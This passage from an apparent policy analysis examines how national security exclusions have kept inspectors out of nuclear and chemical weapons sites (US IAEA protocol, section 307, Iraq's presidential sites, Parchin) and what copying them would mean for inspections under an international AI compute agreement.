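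Commercial and military customers also share suppliers, which is much weaker evidence of overlap. CoreWeave, which rents chips to the largest AI developers, announced in July 2026 that it would also offer its platform to US intelligence and defense agencies, together with the contractor Leidos. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that the platform will run inside sealed facilities accredited for classified intelligence, with Leidos handling the accreditation and secure design. The agencies will therefore use the same company and kind of cloud as the AI developers, but apparently in separate rooms. Microsoft also supplies both kinds of customer. Federal agencies can run ChatGPT Gov, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for them in 2025, in either Microsoft's ordinary cloud or Azure Government, its cloud for the public sector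 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). No frontier developer is publicly known to do classified work on the chips that train its commercial models.

A data center that serves both military and commercial customers faces an extra risk of attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain for supporting US military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A government that fears such attacks has reason not to tell foreigners which buildings are used for military work. But inspectors looking for large training runs don't need that information, and a government that closed only its military sites to them would reveal which sites those are.

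### How much would an exclusion hide?

An invented example shows how much depends on where the government draws the boundary. Suppose that a campus has 100,000 chips, of which 2,000 sit in a classified enclave. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, and training uses 40% of that on average. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time:

- the enclave can do 2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 6×10^24 operations;
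- the other 98,000 chips can do about 3×10^26.

Suppose also that an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. The government could protect the same secrets by excluding either the enclave or the whole campus from inspection. Excluding only the enclave hides 2% of the campus's capacity, which would need about four years to reach the limit on its own. If the whole campus is excluded, the 98,000 commercial chips could complete a banned run in about a month, unseen by inspectors.

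Excluding the enclave from inspection is safe only if the enclave is small. About 32,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations within the 90 days, so the other members of the agreement would want some assurance that the enclave had 2,000 chips and not 40,000.

Whether the enclave can stay closed to inspectors also depends on the agreement's compute limit. The enclave would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about two weeks, and its limit of 10^23 for retraining older models in a day and a half. The 10^23 limit would apply to retraining an existing commercial model on classified data. Under an agreement that strict, even a 2,000-chip enclave would need some kind of check. If the limit were 10^26, other countries could probably accept leaving it closed.

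### Are the weights themselves a military secret?

A government could object that if US forces use a model to help choose targets, its weights are part of a weapon system and are as sensitive in a commercial data center as on a classified network. Brookings similarly treats weights, chips and training data as strategic national assets that foreign intelligence services may try to steal or sabotage, though it is concerned with data centers abroad, not inspections.

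The commercial weights need protection too, because a rival with a copy could search at leisure for inputs that make the model fail. The military version may be only a light adaptation of the commercial one, in which case many of the same weaknesses would probably carry over.

But a developer can usually protect the weights without closing the building to inspectors. Inspectors can count chips and measure power while the developer keeps the weights encrypted and out of their reach. The objection is stronger against inspectors who review code and training data before a large run, as the draft treaty would require. The government would have a fair case for controlling what those inspectors can copy or take away.

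The objection also has little to do with defense contracts, because a rival would want the weights of the best American model whether or not the Pentagon used it. If sensitive weights were enough to exclude a site, nearly every frontier training site would be excluded, leaving almost nothing to inspect under an agreement. The objection doesn't apply at all to Meta's Llama, whose weights are already public.

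Weights trained on classified data are different because they may contain the secrets themselves, so the objection to inspection holds wherever they are stored. Under the plan that The Decoder describes, the Pentagon would own the data, but it is unclear who would own the retrained model or whether it could leave the accredited data center. If a developer brought the model back to its commercial cluster, perhaps as a starting point for its next model, that cluster would hold classified information. The government would then have a genuine reason to restrict inspections there, which it could have avoided by keeping the retrained model in the accredited data center.

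## How can a Pentagon contract already keep nuclear inspectors out of a site?

The United States already has a procedure for keeping International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of defense contractors' buildings. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. A Pentagon official can request a site's exclusion because of a contract there, but exclusion is not automatic. The IAEA cannot contest the result. This is the closest working precedent for an AI agreement. The large difference is that the United States may legally build nuclear weapons, so it has little to gain from cheating on these inspections.

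### Why the United States accepts inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. All other members must accept IAEA safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting checks, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

The United States has no duty to accept nuclear inspections, but President Johnson offered in 1967 to accept them at civilian sites to show that inspections would not put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), calls this offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. The resulting safeguards agreement took effect in 1980.

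Much the same happened in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive Iraqi weapons program that annual IAEA inspections had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places at short notice. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted a stronger text because it would not bind the United States. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as possible, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

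Both US agreements contain a national security exclusion. Under the 1980 agreement, as posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the government gives the IAEA a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance" and can add or remove facilities as it deems appropriate. Article 1.b of the US Additional Protocol lets the United States exclude anything it decides would give the IAEA access to such activities or to associated locations or information. Apart from this article, the US text is nearly identical to the one that states without nuclear weapons sign, according to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

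### One contractor, step by step

Suppose a hypothetical company makes centrifuges for civilian uranium enrichment and also does reactor research for the Pentagon. The company must report its centrifuge manufacturing to the Commerce Department because the United States has to declare that activity under the Additional Protocol.

The company must also notify the Pentagon if it has to report any of its activities, even purely civilian ones. The DFARS's *Contract clause*, part of the department's purchasing rules, adds this requirement to contracts for research or major weapons programs that involve radioactive material or nuclear power technology. The company notifies its program manager, the official responsible for the Pentagon project.

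The program manager then has two options under the DFARS's *National security exclusion*, section 204.470-2 of the same rules. The manager can assess whether the IAEA could have access to the site, and by what means. Or the manager can write a justification for excluding the site and send it to the treaty office of the relevant part of the department. The choice thus starts with someone whose main job is to deliver a military project, and who may see an inspection mostly as a nuisance. (The section was still in the rules in May 2026, but the Pentagon is rewriting them, as *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) describes, so its number may change.)

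A wider review follows under the Department of Defense's Instruction 2060.03, *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019). An official called the nuclear treaty manager collects the proposed declarations from the civilian agencies and circulates them to the military services, commands and defense agencies, which have 60 calendar days to identify any they want to exclude. The treaty manager checks their requests, combines them into one list and sends it to the Commerce Department, which leaves those entries out of the declaration.

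If the Pentagon excludes our company's centrifuge plant at this stage, the IAEA never receives the entry and may not know there was anything to ask about.

If the plant stays in the declaration, the IAEA can request a visit, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. The company cannot admit the inspectors on its own, because federal law (22 USC 8121) bars any such visit that the government has not authorized. A team of US officials escorts the inspectors. If the Pentagon members of that team think the visit would expose military work, they can withhold their agreement and refer the matter upward. If there is no time to settle it, they must apply the exclusion until it is settled, which keeps the inspectors out in the meantime.

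### How far the exclusion reaches

The instruction covers current and former sites that the Pentagon owns or leases. It also covers all programs the Pentagon funds that are associated with the military, national security or homeland defense, including research and development, supply, infrastructure and personnel. The glossary extends this to any space that the department has "used". The definition of protected information includes unclassified information, so the work does not have to be secret.

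The Pentagon also excludes from inspection any location whose proximity to, or association with, a defense site could give the IAEA access to that site. Our company's centrifuge plant has no military purpose, but the Pentagon could exclude it if inspectors would walk past the reactor laboratory on their way there. The instruction does not define "association" or set a maximum distance.

If the reviewers lack essential information, they exclude the site until they have it, and the instruction sets no deadline for obtaining it. They can also exclude a site that the IAEA already inspects, for a fixed period or indefinitely, if circumstances change. The listed reasons include a change in "acquisitions", the Pentagon's word for what it buys, so a new defense contract could presumably close a previously open site to inspectors.

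The instruction does tell officials to use managed access as far as possible before excluding inspectors. An arrangement attached to the protocol lists suitable measures, such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and, in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas. These measures restrain officials during a visit, but many sites may already have been ruled out by then. The Pentagon declares nothing itself, and Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2004 that the department expected to consider managed access only at sites the Energy Department had declared.

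The current version of the instruction dates from September 2019 and replaced one from 2008. The Department of War's *DoW Instructions*, an official list with entries up to August 31, 2026, shows no later changes.

### Who can object?

Linton Brooks, who then ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the Senate committee that the United States could invoke the exclusion without explanation and that the IAEA had "no right to challenge or question" it. Esper said the government could keep inspectors out "anytime, anyplace". This makes Article 1.b a self-judging clause, a security exception that the state alone decides when to invoke, which leaves a tribunal little or nothing to review.

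Inside the government there are several checks, but none of them is independent. The treaty manager reports exclusions to senior Pentagon officials and to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A compliance group can take up problems, and disputes with other agencies go through an interagency process. But the committee's report states that the affected department alone decides whether to use the exclusion. (The 1998 chemical weapons statute, by contrast, gives the power to refuse an inspection to the president.)

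The U.S. Senate required the president to certify that regulations would govern how officials use the exclusion, and that those regulations would follow agreed principles. The principles are in a classified study, so outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon follows them.

The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also requires the president to send Congress a list each year of the sites that the government is adding to or removing from the declaration, with reasons. Congress must receive the list at least 60 days before the declaration goes to the IAEA. The list would reveal the removal of a site that the IAEA already knew about, but it does not have to include sites that the Pentagon excluded before they entered the declaration.

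Article 1.b allows the United States to exclude sites but does not require it to. Section 8161 of the statute, however, bars the government from declaring any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or letting the IAEA inspect it. To open such a site, a president would have to either decide that it no longer had that significance or get Congress to change the law.

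Congress also restricted environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect material such as dust or water and test it for traces of nuclear work. The president must first find that the sampling is necessary to improve the detection of secret nuclear activities in countries without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. The president cannot justify the sampling as a good example for other countries.

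The chief safeguard against a designation made mainly to escape inspection is the conscience of the officials involved. Brooks told the senators that this was a national security exemption and not a "national inconvenience exemption", and the instruction requires reviewers to approve declarations that have no connection to sensitive defense work. If reviewers ignored that requirement, a colleague might object, but nobody outside the government would be able to tell.

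### How often has the Pentagon used it?

The government does not appear to have published a count. The nearest figure comes from the Department of Defense (2008), which estimated in a paperwork notice, before the first US declaration, that contractors would send it 300 notifications a year. The figure is also for notifications that start the process, any number of which might have ended with the IAEA getting access.

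In 2009 the Government Printing Office accidentally posted the first draft declaration, 266 pages long, on its website. Congress's auditors at the GAO investigated. Officials told them that the release had apparently done no harm, because the Pentagon and three civilian agencies had already checked that the draft contained nothing of direct national security significance (*Managing Sensitive Information*, 2009). The draft therefore shows what the United States was willing to declare, but not how much the reviewers had left out.

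In 2002 the US ambassador to the IAEA wrote that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of the exclusion and of managed access. The IAEA has seldom tested this. According to the Senate committee, between 1993 and 2004 the IAEA inspected US sites only at the government's request, and only sites with nuclear material that the military no longer needed.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has abused the exclusion, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the secrecy would hide most abuses and the United States has had little motive to commit any.

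### Why most countries have no such exclusion

Unlike the United States, a state without nuclear weapons cannot exclude a site on national security grounds under Article 1.b, or manage inspectors' access on those grounds. It can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety requirements, or prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons. It can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine reactors, under separate rules.

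The difference makes sense because the inspections serve different purposes. In Japan or Brazil, inspectors check whether the country is keeping its promise not to build nuclear weapons, and a general exclusion would give it an obvious place to break that promise. The United States never made that promise, and the Senate committee said there is little for the IAEA to discover there. In testimony reported by the Arms Control Association, State Department official Susan Burk defended the US inspections as serving a "political purpose", to show support for the system. An exclusion therefore does little damage to the US inspections, since their purpose is mainly symbolic.

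An AI agreement that limited training in the United States and China would put both countries in Japan's position, with inspectors checking that they kept to a limit they had accepted. The US exclusion would be the wrong model for such an agreement because it comes from one in which the United States accepted no limit on its own weapons.

### The same wording in an AI agreement

If negotiators copied Article 1.b anyway, and the Pentagon applied it through a version of the same instruction, an AI notification clause would presumably appear in AI contracts, just as the nuclear clause appears only in contracts that involve nuclear material or technology. OpenAI, Google and xAI all have AI contracts with the Pentagon.

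On a campus with a classified enclave, the commercial chips in the next hall could qualify for exclusion from inspection through proximity, even if military and intelligence agencies never used them. A developer's main training site some distance away might qualify through association, since it produces the models that the military runs. If the Pentagon paid for any model refinement there, the government could argue that the site housed a defense-funded program. The commercial data centers planned for Fort Bliss and Dugway might qualify just because they would stand on Army land.

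Officials would still have to decide that an inspection would expose something of direct national security significance, and for many commercial buildings an honest official would decide that it wouldn't. But the other members of the agreement would have no way to tell whether a decision was honest.

The exclusions would also tend to accumulate, because the nuclear instruction covers former defense sites as well as current ones. A site added to the excluded list under a new contract would not necessarily come off when the contract ended. Officials can recommend lifting an exclusion at that point, but the instruction does not require them to. Anthropic, for example, lost nearly all its classified work within months in 2026, but any of its sites that had been excluded could have remained so.

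The 60-day review would be a problem even if every decision were honest. Nuclear plants take years to build, so a two-month delay in declaring one rarely matters. But the 98,000 commercial chips on the hypothetical campus could finish two training runs of 10^26 operations before the reviewers had to decide whether to declare the site. If the reviewers then found information missing, the site would stay closed to inspectors longer.

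Copying the managed access measures in a data center would cause a different problem, because the computers are what inspectors need to check. At a centrifuge plant, inspectors are interested in uranium and machinery, and the operator can switch off the computer screens without hiding either. If a data center operator logged off the computers and covered the displays, inspectors could still count the chips but would learn almost nothing about how the chips had been used.

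American officials might find the exclusion's breadth less appealing once they considered that China would surely insist on the same terms. China could then bar inspectors from any data center it associated with its armed forces, and the United States would have no right to ask for a reason.

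## Can the US President refuse a chemical weapons inspection?

US law lets the president refuse an inspection, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not. The convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Any of its 193 members can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The convention has no national security exclusion like the one that lets the Pentagon keep nuclear inspectors out, but Congress put one into the US law that implements it.

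The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match for an AI agreement than the US nuclear inspections are. The United States accepted the same ban as every other member, so inspectors would be checking whether it was complying with that ban.

### From the request to the gate

The right to a challenge inspection comes from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A government that suspects another member of a violation sends a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The government must name the country, describe the size and type of the site, and explain what it suspects and why. The accused state need only learn the exact location 12 hours before the inspectors land. No inspector may come from either country.

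The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. That takes 31 votes, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the record of an expert workshop. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Because the threshold is based on all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed.

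Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the accused state persuades 31 other governments to block it within 12 hours. MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, lets either the United States or China prevent a challenge inspection with a single objection.

The two sides next have to agree on the boundary of the site. The requesting state proposes a perimeter, and the inspected state can propose a different one, but Part X of the convention's Verification Annex requires the alternative to include the whole of the original (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expects that a government like Syria's would ask for a much narrower perimeter, which this rule forbids. A wider perimeter can still help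 a state with something to hide, because it keeps inspectors further from the sensitive buildings while they wait and later gives them more buildings to search. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's perimeter stands.

The deadlines run from the moment the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an international airport. For a site that the state has not declared, they are:

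| Hours after arrival | What the inspected state must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 | Started recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | Let the inspectors in |

The state is supposed to provide access as soon as possible, and within 108 hours at most. The Pentagon regards the full 108 hours as an absolute right, according to Tucker, though others dispute this. Access to a declared chemical plant should be much quicker, with at most 24 hours to reach the perimeter and three hours for a briefing.

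While they wait, the inspectors can photograph traffic at the exits and check departing trucks, but they may not search people or private cars, so an employee could drive home with incriminating documents. Watching the exits would achieve even less at a data center, because an operator could delete the activity logs. Chemical evidence is often harder to get rid of. Greengarden mentions a Kurdish village in Iraq where investigators found traces of sarin and mustard gas more than four years after an air raid. An AI agreement that copied the 108-hour limit would therefore need equipment recording inside the building before anyone requested an inspection.

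The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that applies the convention to US companies, sets the same limit in its regulations.

### What can the inspected state withhold?

During those 84 hours, the inspected state can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. As in the nuclear inspections, it can cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. And it can ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings, or of rooms within a building, instead of seeing them all.

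Limiting what the analysis reveals and letting inspectors see only a sample of rooms would suit a data center better than logging off its computers. For example, inspectors might learn only whether a training run had passed the limit, or examine a sample of racks of their choosing.

A state that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' final report goes to all members and must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

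The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse an inspection. Under Article IX, every member "shall permit" the inspection and must provide access within the requested site. Part X of the Verification Annex lets the inspected state protect its national security, but only through managed access and not to "conceal evasion of its obligations". Part X is as binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A government can therefore argue about which rooms the inspectors enter and what they see there, but it can't turn them away because the site is secret.

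In practice a stubborn government could come close to refusing, since the two sides negotiate access to each place. Tucker reports that the briefings at practice inspections of US military sites were among the worst, because officials tended to make them as uninformative as possible. But after practice inspections at their own government facilities, British officials concluded that they could offer some form of access to even the most sensitive buildings. If that is right, a government probably doesn't need the power to refuse outright.

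### What section 307 allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection. Under section 307 (22 U.S.C. § 6727), the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States". The president only has to determine that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country.

The facility does not have to be military or belong to a defense contractor. The section does not define a threat or require the president to try managed access first. Its opening words require a refusal to be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons but give no test for this. The section also sets no expiry date for a refusal and does not provide for review by a court or Congress.

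The president does not have to report a refusal either. The act requires an annual report to Congress on inspections, and the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997) lists its contents. The report covers the costs of inspections, possible industrial espionage, and inspections that were disrupted or delayed in other countries, but not inspections that the president refused at home.

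Congress was stricter elsewhere in the same act. The president can waive the sanctions that follow when a foreign government helps someone leak an American company's secrets from an inspection. But according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Provisions*, the president must certify in writing to Congress that national security requires the waiver, and give reasons. The waiver takes effect only when Congress receives the certificate. Congress could have attached the same conditions to section 307.

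Private owners can also delay a challenge inspection by withholding consent. The government then needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion may well not meet that standard. The convention lets a state take its constitutional rules on searches into account. Once an inspection is authorized, anyone who willfully blocks it commits an offense.

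The act also bars the government from making a company waive its constitutional rights as a condition of a contract, so the Pentagon can't require its contractors to give up their right to insist on a warrant. If Congress repeated these provisions in a law on AI inspections, a developer could delay inspectors without claiming to have any military secrets.

### How the exception became law

The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The Judiciary Committee then took up S. 610, the Clinton administration's bill to implement the convention, and added a power for the President to refuse inspections, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman 2002), a briefing for Congress. The Senate passed the amended bill by voice vote on May 23.

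The committee's additions were meant to protect national security and companies' trade secrets. Orrin Hatch, its chairman, told the Senate that the bill advanced the country's security interests and protected Americans' constitutional rights. Pete Domenici, speaking about search warrants, welcomed the bill's protection against frivolous challenge inspections. Neither senator specifically defended the power to refuse an inspection.

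A better argument for section 307 than the ones its supporters made is that it gives the president a last resort against spying. Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, so a hostile government could ask to see an aircraft factory mainly to spy on it, and the request would probably succeed. British officials took this risk seriously enough to rehearse it. In one exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer came with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

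The exercise doesn't show that a government needs to cancel the whole inspection, though. The convention lets a state reject a proposed observer, as long as the final report records the refusal, and use managed access to limit what the inspectors can see.

Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, supported the bill but objected to this part of it. He told the Senate that refusing a properly authorized inspection would nearly always violate the convention. He also thought the power would do damage even if no president used it, because it would encourage other countries to refuse inspections. He predicted that China would "seize upon the precedent" to undermine the whole system.

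Critics hoped to fix the bill when the House and Senate reconciled their versions, but the House instead copied the Senate's wording into a bill on sanctions over missile technology for Iran. Clinton vetoed that bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions. In October Congress put the same wording into a large spending bill, which Clinton signed.

It is unclear whether any other country has copied section 307. In 2002 Bowman still described this only as something critics feared. But another government might not need its own law, because it could refuse an inspection and point to the American one.

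### Legal at home, a breach abroad

If a president used section 307 to refuse a challenge inspection, the United States would breach the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Section 307 would therefore be no defense against a complaint from another member of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

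But domestic law decides whether the inspectors get in. The officials who control access to the site work for the president, and when a statute and a treaty conflict, US courts generally apply the more recent one. Here that is the act, which Congress passed about a year and a half after the Senate approved the convention. The inspectors can't force their way in. The Executive Council could take up the refusal and recommend action to the full membership, but the site would stay closed in the meantime.

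An AI treaty could run into the same problem if Congress added a national security exclusion to the implementing law after negotiators had agreed on a text without one. A president with a power as broad as section 307's would not legally need a defense contract to refuse an inspection, though a contract would make the refusal easier to justify in public.

### Why has nobody tested it?

No president is publicly known to have used section 307. When Greengarden wrote in 2020, no member of the convention had requested a challenge inspection, and none is publicly known to have done so since. By contrast, the OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017.

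Members have suspected one another of violations. The United States accused Iran in 2000 of continuing to produce chemical weapons, and Cuba has accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base. Researchers documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors had visited one of them, the Barzah research center, the previous November under a separate arrangement and found nothing wrong. The three governments apparently had enough intelligence to choose targets, but they did not request a challenge inspection.

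Section 307 may have done no harm, because governments have many other reasons not to request a challenge inspection. They may have to reveal intelligence sources to support the request, and the accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection of its own. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can claim to have been cleared. China, Iran and Russia have also argued that a state must exhaust consultations before it can request a challenge inspection, although Article IX encourages consultation without requiring it. Nobody requested a challenge inspection in the 18 months before Congress passed the act either, which suggests that other reasons deter governments.

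Section 307 should in one respect have made the United States more willing to request inspections, because the president could refuse any inspection requested in retaliation. Greengarden expects that the Executive Council would block a retaliatory inspection anyway, but this seems optimistic because blocking one takes 31 votes.

More worryingly, section 307 may have helped to make challenge inspections unusable. A government that suspected an American site would have to disclose its evidence and anger the US government to request an inspection that the president could refuse. It might sensibly decide not to ask, and outsiders would probably never hear about that decision. American requests would also carry less weight, because the accused state could answer that the United States reserves the right to refuse inspections itself. Greengarden does not list section 307 among the obstacles, but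 he was considering an American request to inspect Syria, a case in which the section would matter least.

Section 307 was probably a minor obstacle to the chemical weapons convention at most, but a similar power could do much more damage to an AI agreement. By the late 1990s the United States was destroying its chemical weapons, and few governments seriously suspected it of making new ones, so the convention could work reasonably well without challenge inspections there. Under an AI agreement, American data centers would be among the main places inspectors needed to see. If the president could close any of them to inspectors, and China claimed the same right, inspectors might be able to examine sites only in the countries that mattered least.

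## When have states used military or security labels to keep inspectors out?

Inspectors have encountered military and security labels under several arrangements, though nobody has tested the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq used such labels in the 1990s, Iran used them at the Parchin military complex until 2015, and Russia used them at its military biological laboratories after the Cold War. India negotiated its exclusions in advance, as part of a nuclear agreement. The labels usually protected real secrets, and in some cases they also protected evidence of banned work.

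### Iraq's "sensitive" sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had the right to inspect anywhere in the country, alongside the IAEA. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that the Special Republican Guard had hidden missiles and uranium enrichment equipment in the early 1990s, and that the Special Security Organization had helped coordinate this. Because the Special Security Organization also protected Saddam Hussein, UNSCOM could not investigate the hiding of weapons without investigating the people responsible for his safety.

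Iraq's attempts to keep UN inspectors out of sites led to standoffs in March and June 1996, according to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Rolf Ekéus, chairman of the UN inspection commission UNSCOM, then agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq declared "sensitive". Iraq would freeze all movement inside, and up to four inspectors would go in once a senior Iraqi official arrived. Ekéus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that inspectors lost some time but kept control of the site, because they could still watch the exits and fly overhead. The United States disliked the procedures because they limited rights that the Security Council had already granted.

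Iraq often failed to freeze the sites. On September 17, 1997, it declared a building in central Baghdad sensitive and kept inspectors outside for 50 minutes. The inspectors filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a nearby river (UNSCOM, 1997). Iraq also used one site to draw attention from another. Surveillance flights showed that while guards delayed inspectors at one site, vehicles sometimes hurried to another and removed items (United Nations, 1997).

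Within two weeks Iraq was using a stronger label, "presidential." Three times, officials stopped inspectors on the road and told them their destinations were presidential sites and out of bounds. The chief inspector offered to follow the procedures for sensitive sites, but Iraq refused.

### Inside the palaces

In December 1997 Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, went to Baghdad to find out what the new label covered. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told him that nobody could inspect presidential sites, or fly over them, under any circumstances. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) records that Butler asked for a list or a map so that the Security Council could see how much Iraq wanted to exclude. Aziz objected that a map would help the United States bomb the sites, but he also said that the sites were well known to everybody, which makes that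 objection less convincing.

Aziz also claimed that inspectors needed the owner's permission to enter private property, and that his government had no legal authority to ask for it. Butler doubted this, though American owners can also delay a chemical weapons inspection by withholding consent.

The dispute eased only after a UN technical team visited all eight sites in February 1998 and recorded their boundaries and buildings. This ended what an official quoted by the United Nations (1998) called "non-constructive ambiguity". Secretary-General Kofi Annan then signed a memorandum with Aziz on February 23, under which senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors into the sites (Annan's *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*, 1998). The detailed rules, in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), required at least two diplomats on each team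 but let the inspectors choose the date and time of each visit.

About 70 inspectors and 20 diplomats visited the sites between March 26 and April 2. They looked briefly into roughly 1,000 buildings and found nothing prohibited and very little else. Outside Baghdad there were no documents or computers. Iraq said it had emptied the buildings because it expected an American attack. In the report attached to Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), Charles Duelfer, who led the inspectors, pointed out that Iraq had had more than a month to prepare and that the visit was a survey, not a search. He also complained that some diplomats had taken Iraq's side in arguments with his experts.

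The two sides never agreed whether inspectors could keep coming back. Duelfer wanted 24 hours' notice if Iraq redrew a site's boundary, and an Iraqi general refused because giving notice would imply a continuing right of access. Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998. The inspectors left in December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing.

### What was Iraq hiding?

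By then Iraq had no banned weapons left to hide. It had suspended its programs by 1996, though Saddam hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that Iraq blocked inspectors mainly to protect Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and a search of his palaces would have shown how his guards protected him. Two senior security officers supported this account when they told the Iraq Survey Group they had orders to hide war plans, staff lists and anything about Saddam's family from inspectors.

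This was a real secret, and a serious one from Saddam's point of view. But Iraq also used security claims to protect records of its old weapons. In July 1998 inspectors at the Iraqi air force headquarters found a document on the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s war with Iran, and Iraqi officials took it out of the chief inspector's hands. Aziz later said that keeping it was a matter of national security, but another Iraqi official said the reason was that Iran might use it to claim compensation. It is not known which of these two kinds of secret went into the river in September 1997.

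Outsiders mostly guessed wrong about what Iraq was hiding. UNSCOM wrote in October 1997 that full access would very probably reveal banned items, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Iraq had lied so often that confessing did not help it much either. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma*, both new admissions and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Coe and Vaynman think the resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. A government that hides a legitimate secret from inspectors can therefore suffer badly for it, even if it is keeping to the agreement.

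### Parchin

The evidence of a pretext is stronger in Iran. Parchin is a large complex near Tehran where Iran develops conventional munitions. In November 2011 the IAEA published intelligence from some of its member states that Iran had built a large steel chamber there for explosives tests, possibly for nuclear weapons. The agency asked to see the building, and Iran refused on the grounds that it stood on a military site. Iran had always treated Parchin as military, but it had let the IAEA into other parts of it in 2005.

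The refusal lasted about four years. From February 2012, satellite images showed work at the location that the IAEA (2015) said had probably compromised its ability to verify what had happened there. In 2015, Iran and the IAEA agreed on an unusual arrangement, separate from the 24-day access procedure in that year's nuclear deal. Iranians collected the samples while IAEA inspectors directed them without being physically present, according to the Belfer Center. A few days later, on September 20, Director General Yukiya Amano made the agency's first visit to the building.

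Amano saw no chamber, and the samples contained two particles of uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few for a firm conclusion. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) nevertheless rejected Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals. It also concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003.

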